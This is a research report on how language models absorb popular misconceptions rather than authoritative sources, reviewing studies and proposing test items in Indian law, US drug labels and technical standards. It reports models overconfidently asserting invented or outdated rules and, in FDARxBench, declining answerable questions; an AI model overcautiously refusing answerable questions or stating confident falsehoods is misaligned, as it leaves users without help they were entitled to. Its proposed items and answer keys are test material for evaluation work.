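*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that accurate writers share features, such as a formal style, and that models learn to represent these writers as a group, called a "truthful persona". A model that has learned this persona could write as a truthful person would, even on a new topic.

To test the idea, they trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on correct answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, then tested it on the rest. The proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers made the model less truthful. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the model had probably learned a general way of answering.

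That general way of answering may have been fairly superficial, though. The correct answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "No", so a model could learn to contradict the question without learning anything about truthful writers. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, the proportion of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

An experiment with invented arithmetic helps clarify when a truthful persona can form. Joshi and colleagues gave each arithmetic symbol a true meaning and a false one, and simulated several writers who used one or the other. In one version, some writers nearly always used the true meanings. The model then predicted that a new writer who resembled them would be right about a symbol it had never seen that writer use. In the other version, each established writer was right about some symbols and wrong about others,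 and the model predicted a false answer even from a new writer who had been right about every symbol so far. The model could therefore generalize a writer's accuracy to a new symbol only if the established writers who were right about one symbol tended to be right about others.

They also found that the model's internal states contained both the true and the false answer, whichever one it was about to give. If large models do the same, post-training could change which answer a model gives without teaching it any new facts.

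Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They invented two sources, each named with a random string, that defined made-up words as the names of famous people (for example, that "xyz" means Cleopatra). The model first trained on these definitions along with questions and answers that agreed with one source and contradicted the other. It then trained on new definitions from both sources, without questions and answers to confirm or contradict them. Afterwards, its answers reflected the reliable source's new definitions more than the unreliable one's.

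The effect was small. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The researchers used only artificial data and could not fully explain the effect. In one variation particularly relevant to popular errors, the source names were a 95% reliable guide to accuracy, and the model absorbed the better source's false definitions more than the worse source's true ones.

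*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar experiment with GPT-3, in which two fictional news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. When the other training examples supported one outlet 75% of the time, the model repeated that outlet's description for 92% of new chatbots. This looks like more than frequency matching, but a slight preference for that outlet would be enough to produce it if the test recorded only the most probable answer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as a kind of inference, in which a source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains the rest of the training text.

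A model may already have similar preferences from its original training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of fictional people, written in different styles. The model gave a higher probability to the newspaper version than to the social media version in 60.7% of comparisons, and to the correctly spelled version than to the misspelled one in 59.5%. In the Pythia family, larger models preferred newspaper style more strongly.

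These preferences seem to come from how often a kind of source agrees with other text. When Li and colleagues added extra documents that supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, the preference for newspapers vanished. When nine in ten of the extra documents supported the novels, the preference reversed. The experiment covers only fine-tuning on artificial data, so we can't be sure preferences form the same way during a model's original training. If they do, a model learns to favor the kinds of source that usually agree with most other text, and may still favor them where most text is wrong.

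### What this predicts for specialist myths

None of these experiments used specialist myths, so the predictions that follow are inferences. Free Parking in Monopoly shows why such myths could be hard for a model. Pages that describe the jackpot all make much the same error, rather than many different ones. A blog that gets Free Parking wrong is probably right about passing GO, so its other statements would barely help a model detect the error.

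Source quality may not help much either. Suppose 60 of the 100 imaginary pages are formal and 15 of those are right, while the other 40 are casual and 5 of those are right. A model that used style perfectly would give the authoritative answer a probability of 25% on formal pages and 12.5% on casual ones. Even on formal pages, the popular answer would still be three times as likely as the authoritative one.

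If this reasoning is right, two myths with the same support share could differ in difficulty. A model should learn the right answer more easily when websites make different errors, such as misstating a dose in different ways, than when they all copy the same error word for word. Test builders could check this by recording how many different wrong answers circulate, as well as how common they are in total.

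The effect of scale would also depend on where an error appears. Larger models seem to be more sensitive to style and source, which should help them avoid errors found mostly on casual pages but could make them more likely to repeat errors found on professional-looking ones. A test that mixed the two kinds of error could show no trend with size even if both effects were strong. Repetition may matter as well. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given conflicting documents in the prompt favoured more credible sources, but they needed special fine-tuning to disregard how often a claim was repeated.

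The best reason for optimism is that pages quoting an authoritative text are probably right about it much more often than other pages. A question that mentions the text resembles those pages, so even a frequency-matching model might answer it correctly. The same model might give the popular answer to "What happens on Free Parking?" and the correct answer to "What do the printed rules say about Free Parking?" A fair test needs the second wording, but it should also include the first, because people who have picked up a popular error may not know there is a text to ask about.

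## What do such disagreements look like in law?

A legal question has a definite answer only for a particular place and date. In India, for example, a buyer's right to make a reluctant seller go through with a sale may depend on whether they signed the contract before or after October 2018. Popular pages often leave out the place or date. They can also mislead because laypeople misunderstand a rule, a legislature amends it, a court overrules the case behind it, or a reader applies it in the wrong country.

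### What makes a legal text authoritative

In most countries, the constitution ranks highest among legal sources, followed by the statutes that the legislature passes, and then the regulations that ministries or agencies issue under those statutes. When two conflict, the higher-ranked one normally applies.

Court judgments are harder to classify because their authority varies by country. In common-law countries such as India, England and the United States, a higher court's ruling is a precedent that binds the courts below it. That ruling can settle what a statute means, so the authoritative text for a test item may be a judgment rather than the statute it interprets. In civil-law countries such as China, judges rely mainly on statutes.

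Each of these texts applies only within its jurisdiction and only from the date it takes effect, which may not be the date in its title. India's Specific Relief Act, which covers remedies such as forcing someone to carry out a contract, is dated December 1963 but took effect in March 1964. A vote or a ruling can also make a legal answer wrong overnight. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, contrast this with medicine, where the facts of biology stay mostly stable.

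### A lay belief to check against a statute

Some property owners believe that they can change the locks on a tenant who stays after the lease ends, because the property is theirs. But under Section 6 of the *Specific Relief Act* (1963), as published on the Government of Delhi's website, people who lose possession without their consent and "otherwise than in due course of law" can sue to get it back, "notwithstanding any other title that may be set up". Owning the property is therefore no defence. The tenant must sue within six months and cannot use this section against the government. The owner can still bring a separate case to establish title.

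A test item could be: "Under section 6 of India's Specific Relief Act, can an owner who changed the locks without going to court defeat the tenant's suit by proving ownership?" The authoritative answer is no, and the lay answer is yes. But nobody has counted how many pages give each answer. Lawyers who advise tenants may correct the lay belief on so many pages that q is high. The item would then be a control, even though the belief looks like a popular myth.

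### An amended statute

The same Delhi page was still showing the old section 20 of the Act in January 2026, more than seven years after India's parliament replaced it. Under the old section, the power to order specific performance, which means making someone carry out a contract, "is discretionary". Rab (2021) explains that Indian law traditionally treated damages as the main remedy for a broken contract and specific performance as an exception. The 2018 amendment made specific performance the default, with some exceptions. A page that presents the old discretion as current law is outdated, even if it is on an official website.

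The amendment also used section 20 to introduce substituted performance. If one party breaks a contract, the other can have someone else do the work and recover the cost. They must first give at least 30 days' written notice, and the party in breach must then refuse or fail to perform. The wording is in *Section 10 in The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act, 2018* (2018) on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian law.

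John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, built a test case on this rule. A seller breaks a contract for the sale of property. Without giving written notice, the buyer immediately hires a third party to complete the transaction, then sues the seller for the cost. Can the buyer recover it under the amended Act? As an item, the case looks like this:

| Part of the item | Content |
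|---|---|
| Authoritative answer | No, because the buyer gave no written notice of at least 30 days |
| Authoritative text | Section 20(2) of the Specific Relief Act, as amended in 2018 |
| Likely popular answer | Yes, because the party who broke the contract must pay for a replacement |
| Jurisdiction and date | India, for contracts made on or after 1 October 2018 |
| Support share (q) | Unknown |

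This report infers the popular answer from the study's marking scheme, under which a response fails if it allows recovery on pre-amendment principles. The old section 20 did not deal with replacement costs, so a reader is more likely to get the popular answer from a general explanation of damages that doesn't mention the notice rule. This item therefore mixes an outdated statement with an omission.

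The question also has to be worded carefully to fit the statute. Section 20 applies "except as otherwise agreed upon by the parties", so the question should say that the contract contains no clause about notice. "Can the buyer recover anything?" would be a poor question, because subsection 4 preserves the right to claim ordinary compensation and a buyer who gave no notice might still recover some money that way. A building contract would be a better example than a property sale, because a third party can finish a wall but cannot sell someone else's house.

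### What the Indian study found

In early 2026, John and colleagues gave three consumer products 60 cases, 50 on established contract law and 10 on specific relief and the 2018 amendment. They removed names and dates to make it harder for the systems to recognise famous judgments. Each system had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| System | Correct on older doctrine (50 cases) | Correct on amendment cases (10) | All errors | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 |
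|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 46 (92%) | 7 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 40 (80%) | 6 (60%) | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 36 (72%) | 5 (50%) | 19 | 19 |

All three did worse on the amendment cases, by 20 to 22 percentage points. The researchers suggest that models favour the old rule because their training text contains so many older judgments, an effect they call "precedent overfitting". This explanation resembles frequency matching. They present it as a hypothesis because they had no access to the systems' training data or internal workings.

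Ten cases are too few to establish even the drop with much confidence. If errors fell at random across the 60 cases, ChatGPT would do at least this badly on the ten about 8% of the time, and each of the other two systems about 16% or 17% of the time. The agreement between the three systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same ten cases. Not all ten test the amendment, either. The researchers label one a control case, and another rests on a 1954 Supreme Court judgment.

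The amendment cases may also be harder. Several depend on an exact detail, such as the 30 days' notice or a court's 12-month limit for finishing a case. On the notice question, Perplexity invented a "7-day cure period", which is in neither version of the law. That looks more like filling a gap in memory than copying an outdated page. Perplexity also searches the web before it answers, so its errors may come from the pages it found.

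We can't attribute the high confidence to the amendment either, because Meta AI gave a score of 9 or 10 for all 19 of its errors, and 14 of those were on older doctrine. The prompt told each system to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which the researchers acknowledge may have raised the scores.

An answer key can become outdated within a few years. One test question is whether the 2018 amendment to India's Specific Relief Act applies to contracts made before it took effect. India's Supreme Court held in August 2022 that it does not (LiveLaw, 2022). The court recalled that judgment in November 2024, and Bar and Bench's *2018 amendments to Specific Relief Act retrospective* reported the new ruling as holding that the amendment does apply to earlier contracts. In October 2025, the court said that the amendment does not apply to earlier transactions, according to LiveLaw's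 *2018 Amendment To Specific Relief Act Is Not Retrospective, Clarifies Supreme Court* (2025).

The study's answer key lists the point as unsettled, and a model is marked wrong if it presents the 2022 ruling as current law. A model could therefore reach the same conclusion as the court's most recent ruling and still lose the mark for relying on the wrong judgment. The test needs a rule for resolving disputed answer keys before it can include a question like this.

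### Overruled cases

When a court overrules a precedent, articles and older judgments that rely on it stay online. A model's training data may contain many descriptions of the old rule and few of its replacement. Overruled cases are therefore a promising source of test items, but the main existing test measures something else.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tests five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each made up of a decision and the case or cases it overruled. The pairs come from a list in the Constitution Annotated, a reference work on the US Constitution. The list includes a case only if a majority of the court explicitly overruled it. The researchers gave the models the full text of the later decision and asked three kinds of question.

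For the first question, the models had to name the case that a given decision had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5 got 71%. For the second, they had to confirm a true statement that one named case had overruled another. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and wrongly answered "false" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. For the third, the statement was reversed to say that the earlier case had overruled the later one. Both models rejected this every time, which they could do by comparing the dates.

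On the first question, GPT-5's accuracy was 82% for decisions since 1954 but 35% for those before 1882. The older group has only 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got six right. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to unfamiliar language and training on mostly modern legal texts. GPT-5 may also have memorized some of the modern cases, so that it didn't need to find the answers in long judgments.

Because the models had the judgment in front of them, these results mainly measure how well they read it. They do not show whether a model would repeat an overruled rule from memory, and newer models have since replaced all five. A researcher could still use the list of cases to ask a closed-book question about the legal point on which the two decisions differ, then count how many pages give each answer.

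### Rules from another country

A legal rule can be correct in the author's country but wrong in the reader's. In American law, for example, a minor's contract is generally voidable, meaning that the minor can keep or cancel it. In India, a minor's agreement is void from the start under section 11 of the Contract Act and a 1903 judgment. An English-language model has probably seen a lot of text about American law, so it could easily give the American answer to a question that doesn't name the country.

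The Indian study counts the minor's agreement among its 50 control cases, but if most English-language pages give the foreign rule, the case is a contradiction rather than a control in the sense used here. The rule that a counter-offer rejects the original offer would be a better control, because Indian and English law agree on it. The study also tests this rule, using an English case from 1840. For all the cases based on English judgments, John and colleagues took the correct answer from Indian law.

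*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) warns that findings from English-language legal tests do not necessarily apply to other legal systems. The researchers tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 questions about Colombian law. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

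The models may have made the same errors because they learned the same popular mistakes, but the questions themselves could also explain the errors. People wrote the wrong options to be tempting, and some of the hardest questions had other problems, such as depending on a document the models did not receive. The researchers didn't trace the errors to web pages or foreign law. A question that tests whether models import foreign rules would need a wrong option that states the rule of a specific other country.

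### Collections of old and new law

Finding amended rules by hand is slow, but some collections record what changed and when. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 dated versions, divided into 64,849 entries. In total, 118 of these versions are later versions of a statute already in the collection, and comparing each with the one before it would show where the text changed. A person would still have to check each change, since many only renumber a paragraph or tidy the wording.

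Xu and colleagues used the collection to test recall. They gave ten models the text of a provision and the date of its version, then asked for its number. The best model identified the right article 58.8% of the time. When models had to recite a provision instead, a recurring error was giving the text of a different version, often an outdated one. A study of amended law would look for this pattern, but the researchers did not compare it with how often each version appears online.

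For European Union law, Molfetta and colleagues used official records of which acts repeal, correct or make obsolete other acts. They had a model write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about 880 pairs of documents. Of these legal studies, this one is the most relevant to scaling because it tests models of different sizes from the same family. Without access to the documents, OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 53.9% with 20 billion parameters and 62.6% with 120 billion. Alibaba's Qwen-3 scored 43.7% with 4 billion and 50.1% with 8 billion. The larger models were better at answering questions about how the acts affect one another, but the questions do not set a popular answer against an authoritative one.

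The researchers also gave the models altered documents that pointed to a wrong answer, and concluded that larger models were more easily misled. The comparison within model families does not support this well. GPT-OSS scored nearly the same at both sizes, 13.7% for the smaller and 13.4% for the larger, and Qwen-3 improved with size from 17.7% to 20.3%. The apparent effect of size comes mostly from comparing families that were also trained differently.

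### Right answers without the governing provision

A model can also give the authoritative answer without identifying the authoritative text. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) tested four models on 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each with a verified answer and governing provision. Liao asked the models to reason step by step but did not ask for citations. They usually cited statutes anyway, so Liao could score the answer and the citation separately.

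In criminal law, between 24.0% and 42.4% of responses, depending on the model, had the right answer but did not cite the governing provision. Another 15.2% to 21.7% cited the provision but had the wrong answer. In civil law, the share with the right answer but without the governing provision reached 63.1% for Google's Gemma model. On one inheritance question, Gemma chose the correct option in all five attempts but cited a different set of articles each time, never including the governing one.

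These figures probably overstate the problem. A response with no citation counts as a miss, and so does one that cites another relevant provision. A model can also find the right option by eliminating the others. Even so, models show a similar weakness in free-text answers about Colombian law. Manrique and colleagues had a model check 5,140 citations, and it judged 53.2% correct. Nearly all the rest pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4.

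In a test of popular error, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the statute. The model may have learned the answer from a textbook or a corrected web page, or guessed it. Recording citations would help to separate these cases, but how often models cite depends on the prompt. When Liao added a sentence telling models they could leave out an article number if unsure, three of the four went from giving citations in at least 70% of civil-law responses to about 5%, while their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

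## What do such disagreements look like in pharmacology?

Popular drug information seems to leave out risks more often than it contradicts the official text. The most detailed study therefore measures omission. It found that larger models learned many more facts about what drugs treat, but few more about whom they can harm. Some popular advice does directly contradict the official text, such as common advice about taking one antibiotic with milk, but test questions about these contradictions need careful wording to be fair.

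### What a drug label is

In the United States, the authoritative text on a prescription drug is its label, a long document for doctors and pharmacists rather than the sticker on the bottle. The manufacturer proposes the wording and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it. According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*, the agency will not approve the drug unless it and the manufacturer agree on the text. The manufacturer must update the label if new information makes it inaccurate or misleading.

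An *indication* is an approved use, which requires substantial evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A *contraindication* is a situation in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit, so the patient must not take the drug. The Warnings and Precautions section of a drug's label covers serious risks that call for care but do not always rule the drug out. A question about who "must not" take a drug is therefore about contraindications, and a warning is not enough to support the answer.

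Patients may also receive an official-looking leaflet with their prescription. Neither FDA nor the manufacturer writes or reviews these leaflets, which FDA calls consumer medication information. In a test of popular error, they count as popular secondary sources.

### Early checks of Wikipedia

Researchers were comparing Wikipedia's drug articles with professional references long before language models were trained on them. Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues checked 100 articles against pharmacology textbooks in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014). They found that the German articles were 99.7% accurate and the English ones about the same. However, they used only statements that the textbooks had in common, so the result tells us little about more obscure points, where errors may be more common.

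Omissions and outdated statements seem more typical of Wikipedia's drug articles than outright contradictions. Hunter, Lee and Persaud (2018), in *A comparison of the content and primary literature support*, compared Wikipedia with Lexicomp, a professional drug reference, on 80 points about five common drugs. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) lists this among several audits that found Wikipedia less complete than professional sources. It also describes a 2011 audit of five cholesterol-lowering drugs, which found no incorrect statements but frequent omissions of contraindications and drug interactions. A 2014 study found that more than a third of drug articles had not been updated within a year of an FDA safety warning.

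### Comparing a drug's benefits with its own risks

These audits covered about a hundred drugs at most, and none linked the gaps to errors by language models. Rayeed and colleagues set out to cover more drugs and to link the gaps to such errors. They started with PrimeKG, a database that connects drugs to diseases, and randomly drew three indications and three contraindications for each drug that had enough of both. The 574 drugs with a long enough Wikipedia article gave 1,722 facts of each kind.

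A program then searched for the name of each disease in the drug's English Wikipedia article, in up to 40 research abstracts from the PubMed database, and in the drug's FDA label. Half the abstracts came from a search for adverse effects and contraindications, so that the search would not favour studies of benefits.

A well-known drug has a longer article and more research about it than an obscure one. A comparison of one drug's benefits with another drug's risks might therefore measure fame. Here, each drug's indications are compared only with its own contraindications, which come from the same article. The researchers combined the drugs with a statistic called the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

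OR = Σ(a × e / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

For each drug, a is the number of indications that the text names and b is the number it omits, while c and e are the same counts for contraindications. The total number of facts, n, is six for every drug, so it cancels out. That leaves a count of pairs. Three indications and three contraindications make nine possible pairs, and a × e is the number in which the text names only the indication, while b × c is the number in which it names only the contraindication. Here is an example with invented drugs:

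| Drug | Indications named | Contraindications named | Pairs with only the indication named | Pairs with only the contraindication named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Less well known | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Obscure | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | 3 |

The odds ratio is 6/3, or 2, which means that the odds of the text naming a benefit are twice the odds of it naming a risk for the same drug. The obscure drug has no effect on the result, because its article names none of the six facts. The real figures were:

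| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The ratio for labels is statistically indistinguishable from 1, which suggests that the missing contraindications are not simply too obscure for anyone to write down.

A sentence can name a disease without stating how the drug affects it, so the researchers also had a language model check the sentences. Its judgements matched those of the majority of four human readers on 95.5% of a sample. When the researchers counted only sentences that stated the right relationship, the ratio was 2.70 for Wikipedia, 2.09 for PubMed and 0.88 for labels.

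### What the gap includes

The study uses "contraindication" more broadly than a label does. The four readers classed more than 80% of the sentences about contraindicated diseases as warnings and 10–11% as prohibitions. Only 2.6% of the study's contraindications appear in the label's Contraindications section, and most of the others on the label are in its warnings or lists of side effects. For example, the study lists neonatal jaundice as a contraindication for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The study is therefore better evidence that popular text leaves out harms in general than that it leaves out formal prohibitions.

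PrimeKG also lists about three times as many contraindications as indications, and no short article could mention them all. When Rayeed and colleagues adjusted for the number of facts, Wikipedia was still less likely to mention contraindications. However, among drugs with 13 or more facts of the relevant kind, the gap was only 1.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. These drugs had 1,185 of the 1,722 contraindications. Drugs with few recorded facts may therefore account for much of the overall ratio.

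The researchers checked their method with Hetionet, a database that separates the diseases a drug treats from those whose symptoms it only relieves. Both are benefits, so Wikipedia should name them equally often. Overall, it named 57.3% of the first kind and 56.1% of the second. But among the 51 drugs that had both kinds, the within-drug odds ratio was 2.48, about as high as in the main result. After adjustment for the number of facts, this difference was no longer statistically significant, but the main result still was. The nearly equal rates on FDA labels are stronger evidence than this check that the matching program did not create the main gap.

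### Larger models learned benefits but few risks

The researchers then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2024. Each multiple-choice question offered the correct disease and four random ones, so guessing would score 20%. The test had 600 questions each on indications, contraindications and off-label uses, for which doctors prescribe a drug without formal approval.

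| Parameters | Indications | Off-label uses | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.7% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| 3 billion | 45.3% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| 7 billion | 50.8% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| 14 billion | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% |

Accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications and 5.0 on contraindications from the smallest model to the largest. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little about contraindications for the models to learn them. Off-label uses fit this explanation, since they fall between indications and contraindications both in the models' accuracy and in how often Wikipedia mentions them.

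Still, Wikipedia's omissions can directly explain only a little of the gap. Among facts that Wikipedia did not mention, the largest model got 42.9% of indications and 26.2% of contraindications right. Among facts that Wikipedia did mention, the model got 84.2% and 40.0% right. If Wikipedia had mentioned contraindications as often as indications, and accuracy within each group had stayed the same, the model's score on contraindications would have risen only from about 27% to 28.5%.

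Other training text may have the same bias, and repeated mentions may matter more than a single one. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this directly, because the company has not released the training text. The answer key may also be part of the problem. The questions were about which patients "must not be given" the drug, but most of the study's contraindications are only warnings. Even a model that had learned the label well might not choose one of these as the right answer.

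A second test used closely related diseases as the wrong options and let the models choose "Not enough information to tell". All four models tested, from three families, did worse on contraindications, by between 7.9 and 45.9 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 25.1% of the contraindication questions correctly, slightly less than the smallest model's 28.1%. But the smallest model answered 71.4% of the questions wrongly and the larger one only 24.1%, because the larger one chose "Not enough information to tell" about half the time. A tester who looked only at accuracy could mistake these abstentions for inverse scaling.

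Some of these questions required distinctions that the drug's label does not make. The label for ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, warns that the drug can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The warning covers myasthenia gravis in general, but the question's correct answer was "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". Qwen2.5 chose "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia" and was marked wrong.

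### What happens when models can read the facts

In the open-book test, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters received a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed. When the passage named the disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. The models could therefore use safety information at least as well as information about benefits, which suggests they were not simply bad at reasoning about risk.

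Replacing this passage with one from the FDA label raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 contraindication questions whose label named the condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points on the other 211. Across all the contraindication questions, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The researchers also excerpted each passage around mentions of the correct answer or its disease family, information a real search tool would not have in advance.

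None of this shows that models repeat errors from popular sources, because an article that leaves out a warning does not state that the drug is safe. The models were also small and are now old, and current ones may identify many more contraindications.

### A test built from drug labels

Newer and larger models also have trouble recalling labels. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 17,223 questions about 700 FDA labels. FDA staff who assess generic drugs advised on the design and rated a sample of the questions. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models on questions answerable from a single section of the label.

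| Model | From memory | With the whole label | With only the relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2% | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-70B | 23.7% | 52.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 19.5% | 51.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 18.6% | 53.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 54.6% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus | 36.9% | 56.2% | 79.4% |

The larger Llama model recalled far more than the smaller one, although the smaller model's score of 0.2% may mean that it mostly declined to answer. The two Qwen models scored about the same. When given only the relevant passage, every model scored close to 80%, so some of the remaining errors may come from the questions or the marking.

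Xiong and colleagues also included 3,935 questions about terms that do not appear in the label, to see whether models would decline to answer. The strongest models declined about 99% of these, but they also declined too many questions they could have answered.

FDARxBench has no popular answers to compare with the authoritative ones, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model never learned the fact or that it learned a common error. Some of its questions would still be good starting points for finding disagreements between specialist and popular sources. One asks how food affects the absorption of Zorvolex, a painkiller, and a similar question about doxycycline does lead to such a disagreement.

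### Doxycycline and milk

Doxycycline is a tetracycline antibiotic. Calcium can interfere with the absorption of tetracyclines, so many health websites tell readers not to take doxycycline with milk. Patient.info's *Can I take Doxycycline and Milk together?* (2026) recommends leaving at least two hours between a dose and any dairy products. It also suggests taking the drug with dairy-free food if it upsets the stomach.

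The March 2025 revision of the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Doryx, a brand of doxycycline tablets, has a different instruction for the same problem: "If gastric irritation occurs, DORYX may be given with food or milk."

The popular advice may have arisen because writers repeated a general rule about tetracyclines without its exception for doxycycline. A label for generic doxycycline, reproduced by the drug database DrugCentral, states that food, especially food containing calcium, reduces the absorption of tetracyclines, but that the absorption of doxycycline is "not markedly influenced" by food or milk.

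Respected sources repeat the advice too. A patient leaflet from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, recommends avoiding milk with the drug, as does the telehealth company Ro. K Health, another health company, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, advises avoiding dairy for a few hours before and after each dose. If K Health is right, two parts of the US government may disagree, which would make the item harder to defend. However, *Should doxycycline be taken with food?*, a page on Drugs.com, agrees with the label for most brands. These few pages cannot establish q, and counting disputed medical claims across a training collection is a much larger job.

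A fair question would be "Under the US label for Doryx, may a patient take it with milk if it irritates the stomach?" The authoritative answer is yes. The question has to name the brand because, according to the Drugs.com page, patients must take another brand, Oracea, on an empty stomach. It also has to name the country because Patient.info is a British site and the FDA does not regulate British medicines. Asking whether milk has any effect would be a mistake, because "not markedly influenced" does not rule out a small effect.

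The same label also warns that antacids containing calcium impair the absorption of Doryx. This matches the popular advice about calcium, so it can serve as a control item. A model that had learned only the popular advice would get the antacid question right and the milk question wrong.

Even then, a wrong answer about milk would not prove that the model chose the popular advice because it is more common. That advice is also more cautious, and a model trained to be careful about medicines might give it for that reason. A test should therefore also include items where the popular answer is riskier.

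### When the label lags behind the evidence

Oral phenylephrine is a common ingredient in nonprescription cold remedies. Many of these remedies follow an FDA *monograph* instead of having individually approved labels. A monograph is a set of rules that lists permitted ingredients and what manufacturers may claim for them. According to Bishop's *Background and Regulatory History of Oral Phenylephrine*, FDA recognized phenylephrine as a safe and effective decongestant in 1994.

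That claim has persisted even though the agency no longer has confidence in it. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph* recounts that FDA's advisers voted unanimously in September 2023 that the evidence did not show that the permitted dose works. MLO's *FDA proposes ending use of oral phenylephrine as OTC monograph nasal decongestant* (2024) reports that FDA reached the same conclusion after its own review and proposed removing the ingredient from the monograph.

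Only a final order can change what companies may sell, and under the proposal that order would take effect a year after publication. In July 2026, FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* still stated that companies could keep selling the products.

A test that took its answer to "Does oral phenylephrine relieve a blocked nose?" from the monograph would penalise a model for giving the answer that the evidence supports. It would be better to ask whether the monograph permitted the claim on a particular date, or what FDA concluded in its 2024 review. Both questions have definite answers, and neither treats permission to make a claim as proof that the claim is true.

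Prescription labels also change. On 9 November 2026, FDA (2026) required new safety information on the labels of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, because the drugs may increase the risk of a rare but serious eye condition. A closed-book question about that risk would not fairly test a model whose training text predates the change. Each test item should therefore include the label's revision date, so that testers can leave out questions about changes made after a model's training text was collected.

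## What do such disagreements look like in technical standards and finance?

The common advice to change passwords every few months contradicts the current US government guideline, which bars organisations that follow the guideline from requiring routine changes. Other apparent disagreements are less clear. Most email services ignore a rule in the email standard without causing much trouble. Websites seem to explain a US tax rule about selling shares at a loss better than its nickname suggests. The inaccurate account of how banks create money comes partly from textbooks rather than blogs. These cases come from comparing documents rather than testing models, so they show where a model could go wrong but not how often.

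### How to read a technical standard

A technical standard sets out how to build or run something so that it is safe or works with other people's products. Usually only part of the document, called *normative*, is binding on those who claim to follow the standard. The explanations and background are called *informative*.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) labels each section as normative or informative. The document, SP 800-63B-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers how online services should check who is logging in. A passage's position in the document is a poor guide to its status. Appendix A, on password strength, is informative, but Appendix B, on login keys that sync between devices, is normative. The normative section on security levels also contains an informative summary table.

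Within the normative text, certain words in capitals have fixed meanings:

| Word | Meaning in SP 800-63B-4 |
|---|---|
| SHALL, SHALL NOT | A requirement that allows no deviation |
| SHOULD, SHOULD NOT | Recommended or discouraged, but not required or prohibited |
| MAY, NEED NOT | Permitted |
| CAN, CANNOT | Possible or impossible |

Words such as "SHALL NOT" do not express requirements when written in lower case. A blogger who paraphrases "SHALL NOT" as "shouldn't" therefore turns a prohibition into advice, even though the two phrases sound similar in ordinary English.

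Standards also change through new editions and published corrections, called errata. NIST corrected its 2004 login guideline, the *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, in versions 1.0.1 and 1.0.2. Version 1.0.2, dated April 2006, lists the corrections at the end. Most are trivial, but one reflects a decision that a certain class of digital certificate now met the requirements of a higher security level. The correct answer to a test question about that certificate would therefore depend on the version.

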